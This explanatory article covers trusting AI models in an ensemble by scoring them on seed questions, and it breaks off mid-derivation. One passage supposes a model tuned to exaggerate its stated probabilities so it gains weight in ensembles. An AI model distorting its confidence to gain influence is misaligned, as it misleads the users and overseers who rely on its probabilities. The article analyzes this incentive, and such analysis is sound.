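# Using questions with known answers to decide how far to trust each AI model in an ensemble

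## What seed questions measure and how model answers are combined

An ensemble of AI models is a set of models that answer the same question, together with a rule for combining their answers into one. The rule must specify how much weight each model gets. Suppose a user asks three language models whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at the next meeting. Model A gives a probability of 0.90, model B gives 0.40 and model C gives 0.30. The plain average is 0.53, which makes a cut more likely than not. If the user gives model C half of the weight and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the average drops to 0.475, which makes a cut less likely than not.

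The user can't tell from the three numbers alone which treatment is right. Seed questions, whose answers the user already knows, provide some evidence. The user asks the whole panel (the set of models) these questions beforehand and compares each model's probabilities with the known answers. The interest-rate question is a target question, one the ensemble is meant to answer. The practice comes from work with human experts, where its best-known form is Roger Cooke's classical model. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls this type of method ensemble after inference, because the answers are combined only after every model has finished.

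### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) told each model to return a number for every option of a multiple-choice question, with the numbers summing to 1. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave models yes/no claims from a prediction market and asked them to think briefly and then give a single number between 0 and 1.

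Any model can be asked for a probability, but it may not give one. In Douven's study, Gemini Flash at first gave no readable probability on 88% of the items, and a small Llama model refused 22.6% of them. Repeated prompts recovered nearly all of these. How a tester treats the answers that are still missing affects the seed scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal on a four-option question as a random guess at 25%, because dropping it would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) drops unreadable responses and keeps only the questions that every model answered.

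A tester can also read the probability from the model's output. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the tester can look up the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to sum to 1. Companies often withhold access to these probabilities. Michael and colleagues, for example, got no usable ones for DeepSeek's models or for OpenAI's o3. The method is also unreliable when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of the token C mostly reflects that sentence.

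The remaining option is to ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability, so seven "yes" answers in ten runs give 0.7. This multiplies the cost, and it measures only consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every run gives its wrong answer a probability of 1.

No single way of measuring a model's confidence works best for every model. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated probabilities were about as well calibrated as token probabilities, or slightly better. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence in over 90% of answers, right or wrong, while the spread of their output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large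 Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason: inside the models it examined, the signal that tracks accuracy and the signal that sets the stated confidence lie in almost unrelated directions. A model may therefore contain better information about its chance of being right than its stated confidence reflects.

Models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and six question sets, Michael and colleagues found average stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. When models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

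Stated probabilities are also coarse. The non-reasoning models in that study gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers to the lifespan questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three open models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Confidence clustered at high values even when the answers were wrong.

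Part of the cause is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after that training. In their usual chat format, the trained assistants were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average, but the mismatch between their token probabilities and their accuracy was about 16 points larger. The wording of the request also contributes.

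Models tend to be overconfident, but a user who assumed this of every model would sometimes correct in the wrong direction. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four question types on the 200 private questions of ConfidenceBench.

### Calibration, accuracy and three scores

A model is accurate if its answers are right. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives at 70% turn out right 70% of the time. Either can occur without the other. Let the three models from the opening each answer five yes/no seed questions:

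| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability stated for its own answers | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 each time | 0.7 each time |
| Result | right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 3 of 5 right | 5 of 5 right |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.79 | −0.67 | −0.36 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.30 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated and wrong two times in five. Model C never errs, yet its probabilities are 30 points too low. (Five answers are far too few to establish either fact about a real model. They only keep the arithmetic short.)

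The log score is the average of ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. When model A was wrong at 0.9, it gave the correct answer only 0.1. Its five values of p are therefore 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. Their logarithms sum to −3.94, so the average is −0.79. The one confident error contributes −2.30 of that sum. If model A had stated 0.99 for that wrong answer, its log score would have fallen to −1.25. If it had stated 1, the score would have been minus infinity, so testers clip extreme probabilities before scoring. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) clips them to between 0.001 and 0.999. Many papers report the log score with its sign reversed, as log loss or negative log likelihood, in which case lower is better.

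The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated probability of the model's answer and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For model A the squares are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.27. The penalty for a confident error is limited. If model A had given 0.99 instead of 0.9 to its wrong answer, its score would rise only to 0.30. Zheng and Zhang sum the squares over all answer options, which doubles the score for a yes/no question, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

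Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's mean confidence and the share of its answers that are right, calculated within groups of answers with similar confidence and weighted by group size. Model A got two of its three answers at 0.9 confidence right, a gap of 0.233, and one of its two at 0.6, a gap of 0.1. Weighting these gaps by 3/5 and 2/5 gives an ECE of 0.18. Researchers commonly use ten confidence ranges of equal width, and a different grouping can change the result.

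The log score and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. ECE does not guarantee this. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer gets an ECE of zero, even though those confidences don't help identify which answers are wrong. Model B does this. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* that a lower ECE need not bring a lower Brier score. In the table, model C has the worst ECE of the three models but the best Brier score.

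The same caution applies to claims about calibration. ConfidenceBench concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, but it ranks models by Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, and the scores of Gemini and the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. A firmer result is that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

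### Combining the answers

In a majority vote, each model votes for the answer it gives the highest probability, and the size of that probability doesn't affect the result. On the interest-rate question, models B and C vote against a cut, so a cut loses 2 to 1.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the models' probabilities, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where the trust weights wᵢ sum to 1. Equal weights give (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.30)/3 = 0.53. This is above 0.5 even though the majority vote is no, because model A's probability is further above 0.5 than the other two combined are below it.

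The log-odds pool converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), takes a weighted sum, and converts the result back to a probability. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so extreme probabilities have more influence on the result. The odds of a cut are 9 for model A, 0.67 for model B and 0.43 for model C. With weights of one third, the pooled odds are the cube root of their product, 1.37, and the probability is 0.58. With weights of 1, the pooled odds are the product itself, 2.57, and the probability is 0.72.

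So the same three answers yield "no", 0.53, 0.58 or 0.72, because the rules rest on different assumptions about the models. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) describes simple averaging as a compromise between the sources, whereas multiplying odds raises confidence when the sources agree. If two models both state 0.80, averaging gives 0.80, but multiplying their odds gives 0.94. That increase is justified only if the two have separate evidence. In experiments with pairs of models that debated before answering, Elahi and colleagues found that multiplying the odds gave overconfident results, because the two signals partly repeated each other, and that discounting the summed log-odds improved calibration. Models trained on much the same text may well repeat each other even without debating.

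Some methods also drop the rule that weights sum to 1. Peng and colleagues fit any non-negative weights and cap the weighted sum at 1, so their weights act partly as a fitted correction, scaling the combined probability up or down as well as dividing influence among the models.

### Keeping seed and target questions apart

Testers who use seed questions to set weights have to evaluate the ensemble on different questions. If ten models answer 20 yes/no questions by coin flip, the luckiest will get 13 or 14 right on average. A tester who gives that model all the weight and scores the ensemble on the same 20 questions will report an accuracy of nearly 70%, but the ensemble should average 50% on new questions. Fitted weights and corrections can reflect luck in the same way, especially when there are many models and few questions.

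Zheng and Zhang use 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the other 80% as targets, and repeat this over five random splits. Li divides the data in half 100 times. Douven splits by date, fitting the combination on 160 earlier questions and testing it on 94 later ones. This is the closest of the three to real use, where the seeds are always in the past.

A formal split between the questions used to set weights and those used for testing can still leak information. Peng and colleagues freeze their weights before testing, but their main experiments divide related sub-questions at random, so "Will it rain in both cities?" can land in one half and "Will it rain in city A but not in city B?" in the other. They also pick the strongest single model and the best pair by their scores on the test half. They present the comparison as retrospective, and it shows that a good pair existed, but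 a user who had to choose the pair in advance might have done worse. The baseline can benefit from the same kind of choice. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) notes that picking the best single scorer using the test set makes that scorer look better than it could in practice.

*Shrome at Touché* (2026) suggests how much tuning and scoring an ensemble on the same data can inflate its score. Its ensemble combined four copies of one small language model, trained from different random starting points. On the data used to choose the number of copies and the corrections to their probabilities, the ensemble scored 0.903 on F1, an accuracy-like measure. It scored 0.817 on the separate test set, though some of that drop may come from differences between the two datasets.

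### Two things that "trust" can mean

The Brier score splits exactly into three terms when answers are grouped by stated probability. If a is the model's overall accuracy, the score equals the average squared calibration gap, minus the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and a, plus a(1 − a). For model A this is 0.037 − 0.007 + 0.24 = 0.27. Only the first term measures calibration. The second depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the third on how often the model is right. The log score has a similar decomposition. A single score on the seed questions therefore combines what a model knows with how well its probabilities match its chance of being right.

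Zheng and Zhang's results on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, show the mixture in real models. Here a confident error is a wrong answer with a probability above 0.7.

| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% | 0.605 | 0.143 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.2% | 0.778 | 0.080 | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 1.151 | 0.137 | 21.7% |

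Claude and GPT-5.4 have almost the same ECE, though GPT-5.4's log loss is nearly twice as high and it answers far fewer questions correctly. Gemini has the lowest ECE, but Claude has the lowest log loss. Claude has a higher ECE than Gemini but made few confident errors, which suggests that it mostly understated its chances of being right, an error that log loss penalizes less than overstatement.

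Which ranking matters depends on what the user will do with the probabilities. A user who takes them at face value needs calibration, while one prepared to correct them needs answers that carry information, even if the probabilities are badly off. Calibration and informativeness differed widely in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated probability was 0.617, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.5 every time.

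The model was overconfident, and its 0.8 should not have been read as an 80% chance, but the order of its probabilities would still have helped a mathematician decide which problems to try first. The model solved 23.5% of the problems it had rated at 0.75 or above and 7.1% of the rest. A randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes. The model had also picked the problems itself, which probably made the overconfidence worse.

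The user with the interest-rate question faces the same choice. When model A gave a probability of 0.90 on the seed questions, it was right two times in three. The user can cut model A's weight, or keep the weights equal and read its 0.90 as 0.67, which alone lowers the linear pool from 0.53 to 0.46. Model C needs the opposite correction because its seed answers were right more often than it stated, so its 0.30 for a cut should probably be lower.

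## The case for weighting models by their seed scores

A user who has seen model A do badly on the seed questions can give it less influence. Supporters of this approach argue that forecasters should earn trust on questions that someone can check. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that people turn to experts when data and existing models can't supply an answer, so nobody can verify the experts' answers at the time. Seed questions from the same field have known answers, so they offer a way to check the experts. Zheng and Zhang make the same case for language models, objecting that majority votes and plain averages treat every model as equally reliable, which lets a badly calibrated model influence the combined answer as much as a good one.

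On this view, a user who gives equal weights is also claiming that differences between the panel members' scores are noise and will not persist. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, calls this the random expert hypothesis. Cooke tested it on 58 studies with 615 human experts by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times and comparing the real panel's scores with the shuffled ones. If the differences were noise, the real panels' average accuracy scores would fall on average at the 50th percentile of the shuffled scores. They fell at about the 76th, which would happen by chance roughly once in a trillion tries. Cooke still expects the hypothesis to hold in between a fifth and a quarter of the panels, so some groups of experts are interchangeable.

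### Cooke's classical model

In the classical model, experts answer each question with three quantiles, the values they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of the percentage of unvaccinated children in Europe over a past period, which an official report will reveal a month after the experts answer. The three quantiles divide the scale into four intervals, and if an expert's ranges are right, the truth should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

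The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the seed results fit those percentages. Let M be the number of seeds, sₗ the share of true values that landed in interval l, and pₗ the share that should have. The analyst calculates

r = 2M Σ sₗ ln(sₗ/pₗ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The score is the p-value of r: the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would get a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with one, four, four and one of ten true values in the four intervals gets r = 0.89 and a score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds. If the counts are three, two, two and three, so that six of ten true values fall outside the 90% range, r is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

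The test treats the seeds as independent. Ten questions about one topic may provide only as much evidence as four or five independent ones, because an expert who misjudges the topic gets them wrong together. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

An expert could do well on this first score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the second score, information, rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution, usually one that spreads probability evenly over a range covering every expert's answers plus a margin of 10% at each end. If interval l takes up a share bₗ of that range, the information score for the question is Σ pₗ ln(pₗ/bₗ). On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, with half the spread, score about twice as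 much. The analyst averages these scores over the seeds. The score doesn't depend on the true values, so an expert can raise it by stating narrower ranges.

Each expert's weight is the product of their two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, called a linear pool. The table below pairs seed results from Hanea and Nane's examples with invented ranges.

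| | Expert P | Expert Q | Expert R |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Typical quantiles | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Expert R is the most informative of the three but would get less than 1% of the weight even without the cutoff. Cooke designed the product to work this way. Statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude within a panel, whereas information typically varies by a factor of less than three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges.

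Expert Q shows a weakness in the accuracy score. Hanea and Nane created Q by changing four of expert P's medians to match the true values. The score counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so it dropped from 0.83 to 0.39 even though the new medians were exactly right. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between scores above about 0.05. But the weights depend on those differences, so P would get about twice Q's weight if their ranges were equally informative.

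### Why there is a cutoff

Cooke wants a rule under which experts do best by stating what they believe. Multiplying the p-value by the information score doesn't guarantee this alone. With a fixed number of seeds, the p-value can be tiny but never zero, while the information score grows without limit as the quantiles move closer together. In principle, an expert could gain by stating extremely narrow ranges.

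With enough seeds, the cutoff ensures that only honest ranges keep a positive expected weight. Experts who state the quantiles they believe expect the true values to land in the four intervals at the stated rates. Their p-value doesn't shrink with more seeds, and with a cutoff of 0.05 they expect to pass about 95% of the time. Experts who state other quantiles expect different shares, so the sum in the formula stays above zero and r grows in proportion to M. The p-value eventually falls below the cutoff, and the weight becomes zero. The proof assumes that experts regard the seed questions as independent. It also requires many seeds, and with only ten, a slight exaggeration will often pass.

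The theory doesn't determine where the cutoff should be. Cooke describes analysts who fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it low enough to include everybody, or try every possible cutoff and keep the one that gives the combined answer its best score on the seeds. The last option usually gives weight to only one or two experts. Cooke rejects searching directly for the weights that maximize the combined score. With real data, those weights often don't reflect how well each expert did, and experts could distort their answers to influence the result.

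### How language models do on Cooke's kind of question

Cooke notes that the expert "could be a human assessor, a computer code, or some combination". Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models 400 questions of roughly this kind, about personality traits, public health and the labour market. One example was the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers had calculated the answers from raw data, so the models could not recall a published figure. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% interval.

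The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning did not consistently improve the rate.

These models would fail under Cooke's rules. A forecaster with correct 95% intervals would capture four or fewer of ten true values only about three times in a million, so even Opus, the best model in the study, would almost never pass a cutoff of 0.05. Without the cutoff, Opus would get nearly all the weight, because the corresponding probability for capturing one or none of ten, which is typical of Haiku, is about two in a hundred billion. Opus would get that weight for being less badly calibrated, even though most of its intervals don't contain the true value.

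Human panels have the same problem. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. Analysts can make the test less strict by treating the experts as if they had answered fewer seed questions, which brings the p-values closer together. Hanea and Nane advise against this when every expert is very poorly calibrated, and consider equal weights much better. The classical model may therefore offer little reason to prefer unequal weights when it is applied to raw intervals from language models. Hobor and colleagues had to widen the intervals by a factor of two to five to make them contain the true value about 95% of the time, and a user would probably need to do something similar before applying Cooke's weights.

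The result may not carry over to every subject. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) compared AI models' intervals for the coefficients of statistical models with reference values. On a diabetes dataset, Claude's 95% intervals covered all ten values. On a breast-cancer dataset, they covered four of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's covered one. These sets are very small, but they suggest that a tester can't assume a model is equally overconfident in every subject.

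### Zheng and Zhang's version for multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question has no quantiles. A version of the classical model for discrete questions exists, but Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seeds. Zheng and Zhang take a simpler route, in three steps:

1. For each model i and each subject c, average the log score over the seed questions in that subject. Call the result sᵢ.
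2. Turn the averages into weights with a softmax, wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ)/Σ exp(τsₘ), where the sum runs over all models in the panel. The number τ ("temperature") sets how strongly the weights favour high scorers, and its default is 1.
3. Answer each target question in that subject with the linear pool, using these weights.

With τ = 1, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. For the three models in the interest-rate example, these means are 0.45, 0.51 and 0.70, which give weights of 0.27, 0.31 and 0.42. The pooled probability of a cut is 0.49, compared with 0.53 under equal weights. With τ = 10, model C gets 95% of the weight and the pooled probability falls to 0.31. A τ of zero gives equal weights, and a very large τ amounts to picking the model with the best seed score.

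Zheng and Zhang call this Cooke weighting. It keeps the linear pool and the principle that weights should come from seed questions, but it has no p-value, separate information score or cutoff, and these changes affect how the method behaves.

First, a log score doesn't test calibration on its own. Cooke argues that scores for individual questions are generally unfit for weighting experts, and gives the example of an expert who states a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. The expert gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although the forecasts were wrong in the second case. The p-value would be much lower in that case. The objection matters less on multiple-choice tests, where a user mostly wants models that answer correctly, because a log score rewards putting high probability on the right answer. It matters more if the user will treat the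 pooled probabilities as accurate.

Second, Cooke's r grows with the number of seeds, so a difference between two experts counts for more when more questions support it. Zheng and Zhang's score is an average, so the same scores give the same weights after five seeds as after 500. A Bayesian who believed that one of the models was exactly right, and thought them all equally likely at the start, would sum the log scores instead, which is the same as setting τ to the number of seeds.

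Third, a softmax weight is never zero. A poor model keeps some influence however many questions it gets wrong.

The change also weakens the incentive to be honest. The log score is proper, but a weight that grows exponentially with it need not be. If a forecaster wants to maximize the expected value of exp(τs), where s is its average log score over N independent yes/no seeds, it should state the odds it believes raised to the power 1/(1 − τ/N), provided that τ is smaller than N. With 20 seeds and τ = 1, the stated odds are almost the same as the believed odds. With 20 seeds and τ = 10, a forecaster that believes 70% should state 84%. A language model that answers a prompt gains nothing from a higher weight, so this would matter mainly if a developer tuned a model to gain influence in ensembles.

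### What the weights gained

Zheng and Zhang tested the method on selected subjects from MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge, and from the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. The results below are averages over their five random splits. One panel had three strong models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. A second panel added four mostly weaker models: Qwen3.5 Plus, Qwen3.5 35B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS 20B.

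They compared the method with a majority vote, equal averaging and two other ways of using the seeds. Global weighting gives each model one log-score weight for all subjects. Accuracy weighting bases each model's weight on the share of seed questions it got right in each subject.

On the three-model panel there was little to gain. Weighting by log score reached 94.04% on MMLU, compared with 94.19% for the majority vote and 93.86% for equal averaging. On MMLU-Pro it reached 88.03%, two points above equal averaging but only 0.26 points above Claude alone. The seven-model panel separated the methods more clearly:

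| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU Brier | MMLU confident errors | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro Brier | MMLU-Pro confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-score weights by subject | 94.27% | 0.139 | 1.65% | 87.78% | 0.231 | 1.82% |
| Global log-score weights | 93.27% | 0.146 | 1.68% | 86.99% | 0.246 | 1.79% |
| Accuracy weights by subject | 92.72% | 0.157 | 1.75% | 85.30% | 0.264 | 1.82% |
| Equal averaging | 92.10% | 0.166 | 1.68% | 83.81% | 0.277 | 1.76% |
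| Majority vote | 92.27% | 0.143 | 3.20% | 84.22% | 0.259 | 4.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 93.50% | 0.143 | 3.27% | 87.97% | 0.231 | 3.29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 93.62% | 0.122 | 5.92% | 85.52% | 0.263 | 11.23% |

Log-score weights beat equal averaging by 2.2 points on MMLU and 4.0 on MMLU-Pro, which is the study's best evidence for weighting models by their seed scores. Compared with the best single model, the weighted ensemble was 0.65 points better on MMLU and 0.19 points worse on MMLU-Pro. Differences this small are hard to interpret because the five splits reuse most of the same questions, so the variation between them understates how much the results would change on new questions.

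The weighted ensemble made confident errors about half as often as Claude, but so did an equally weighted average of the models. The reduction came almost entirely from averaging, which lowers high probabilities whenever the models disagree. Averaging also lowers the probabilities of correct answers, and the weighted ensemble's calibration error on MMLU, 0.155, was larger than that of any of its seven members.

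Adding the four extra models to the panel lowered the accuracy of equal averaging by 1.8 points on MMLU and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. The weighted ensemble gained 0.2 points on MMLU and lost 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, so the weights protected its accuracy. They protected its probabilities less well, and its log loss rose from 0.265 to 0.331 on MMLU and from 0.485 to 0.558 on MMLU-Pro. A user with these seed results would have done better to drop the four extra models, as a cutoff might have done.

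Zheng and Zhang report some results inconsistently, though none of the discrepancies changes the comparison with equal averaging. Their summary table for the seven-model panel lists Claude as the best single model on both tests, but in their full table Gemini is slightly ahead on MMLU. They credit the weighted ensemble with the best Brier score there, but Gemini's is better. Global weighting scores 93.27% on MMLU in one table and 93.66% in the other. For the three-model panel, according to the appendix text, log-score weighting has the best log loss and Brier score on MMLU, but in the table the majority vote has the best of both. The text and table also disagree about whether the best single model or the ensemble is more accurate on MMLU-Pro, with the single model ahead in the text and the ensemble ahead in the table.

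A separate experiment with pairs of models also supports weighting. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) used 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, another hard multiple-choice test, and split them 500 times into 40% for setting weights and 60% for evaluation. Across 45 pairs, pooling with equal weights lowered accuracy by an average of 0.77 percentage points, while pooling with weights fitted to the calibration questions raised it by an average of 0.51 points. That gain is modest given that each split used 1,200 questions to set the weights.

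Zheng and Zhang also added faulty experts to their panels. Some returned random probabilities, some put high probability on a wrong answer, and others chose the same option every time. As the share of faulty experts grew, the majority vote deteriorated sharply and equal averaging declined steadily, while the methods that used seed scores held up much better. Log-score weights by subject were only slightly better than global weights, since these experts were bad at nearly everything. (Experts that fail in only one subject are a harder test, and there the subject weights had a larger advantage.)

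This experiment supports only the claim that seed questions reliably expose a model that is broken in the same way on every question. Zheng and Zhang built their faulty experts to fail this way, and they acknowledge that real failures may be more complex.

### How strongly the weights favour the best models

Zheng and Zhang write that their method gives most of the weight to the strongest models on the seven-model panel, and to Claude and Gemini on MMLU. The printed formula doesn't seem to produce such weights at the default τ. The weights below are not Zheng and Zhang's figures. They are calculated from the published MMLU results, using performance on the target questions in place of seed scores. The last column shows the weights when the same softmax is applied to accuracy.

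| | Log loss | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 10 | Weight from accuracy, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.307 | 0.193 | 0.522 | 0.157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.329 | 0.189 | 0.419 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.590 | 0.146 | 0.031 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 0.648 | 0.138 | 0.017 | 0.142 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.717 | 0.128 | 0.009 | 0.136 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.919 | 0.105 | 0.001 | 0.137 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.956 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.128 |

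Equal weights would give each model 14.3%, or about 29% for Claude and Gemini together. Those two get 38% with τ = 1, a mild tilt, and 94% with τ = 10. Weights calculated separately for each subject would vary around these values, but with τ = 1 the gaps between models would have to be far larger in most subjects to give the top two most of the weight.

The formula for the weights contains a capital S that Zheng and Zhang never define. If S were the sum of the log scores, the weights would be very concentrated, but the results suggest they were not. On the three-model panel, equal averaging gives Claude and Gemini two-thirds of the weight and has a log loss of 0.277 on MMLU. A seven-model ensemble with over 90% of its weight on the same two models should do about as well. However, the weighted seven-model ensemble has a reported log loss of 0.331, which is closer to the 0.369 from averaging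 all seven equally. The weights in the experiment were therefore probably fairly even, and less concentrated than Zheng and Zhang describe.

A mild tilt is enough to give broken experts little weight. An expert that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 has an average log score of −4.6, and at τ = 1 it gets about a seventieth of Claude's weight. The seven real models all have log losses below 1, so the same τ gives them similar weights. This fits the results, in which the method was robust to faulty experts but no better than Claude alone on MMLU-Pro.

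Zheng and Zhang attribute the advantage of log scores over accuracy to the extra information in the models' confidence. But the seven log losses in the table span 0.65, while the seven accuracies span only 0.20. If both methods used τ = 1, accuracy weighting was close to equal averaging, and its flatter weights may explain part of its disadvantage. A fair test would choose τ separately for each method.

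A larger τ magnifies the effect of luck on the weights. Suppose that a model answers 20 seeds in a subject, and on one of them gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 when it might have given 0.9. That one answer lowers its average log score by 0.34, which reduces its weight relative to the others by 29% if τ = 1 and by 97% if τ = 10. When Zheng and Zhang varied τ on panels with experts that were faulty in particular subjects, moderate values helped and very large ones made the ensemble less robust. A user could choose τ by testing several values on seed questions set aside for the purpose, but that would leave fewer for calculating the scores.

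### Weights from accuracy above chance

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, turn seed results into weights with a power of each source's accuracy above chance. Their task is causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables cause which others. Three statistical algorithms vote on each possible link between two variables, and where they disagree a language model may have a say. If the model's accuracy on a set of test links is a and the algorithms' is b, the model's trust weight is

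(a − 0.5)³ / [(a − 0.5)³ + (b − 0.5)³].

The 0.5 is there because random guessing between two options is right half the time. A source that scores 0.5 or lower counts as zero, and if both sources score that low, each gets half the weight.

Unlike the softmax, this rule gives no weight to a source that does no better than guessing if the other source does better. It is also steeper. With accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, it gives the better source 77% of the weight, whereas a softmax on accuracy with τ = 1 gives it 52%. Applied to the seven models' MMLU accuracies, with chance set at 25% for four options, it would give weights from 0.08 to 0.21, a little steeper than Zheng and Zhang's formula at its default. The rule ignores stated probabilities, so it treats a cautious error the same as a confident one.

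On the largest test network, which had 76 variables, the full system's output needed an average of 28 links added, removed or reversed to match the truth, compared with 40 for the best single algorithm and 69 for the best rival method that used a language model. The system also did better than two simpler ways of settling disputed links, a majority vote of the algorithms and always deferring to the language model. That supports using intermediate weights, although part of the gain may come from another step in the system, which repairs circular chains of causes.

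The test links take their answers from cases on which all three algorithms agreed, and on one of the six networks 7% of those answers were wrong, so the links are not seed questions in the full sense. There are also at most 30 of them. A measured accuracy of 0.80 on 30 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. If the algorithms' accuracy is 0.70, a change of one standard error in either direction moves the model's weight to about 60% or 86%. Cubing the margin over chance makes the weights even more sensitive when both accuracies are near chance. Accuracies of 0.60 and 0.55 give weights of 89% and 11%, although 30 questions are too few to show which source is better.

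## The case for equal weights

Weights from seed questions are estimates, so they partly reflect luck. If the members of a panel are about equally good, errors in the weights can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. A plain average avoids these errors because it has no weights to estimate. Plain averages of forecasts have beaten averages with carefully fitted weights so often that economists call the pattern the forecast combination puzzle.

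### Why fitted weights can lose

Suppose two forecasters estimate the same quantity. Neither leans high or low, and their errors are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the error of the combined estimate has variance

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂².

This is smallest at w* = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), which gives more weight to the more accurate forecaster. At any other weight, the variance is

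V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)²(σ₁² + σ₂²).

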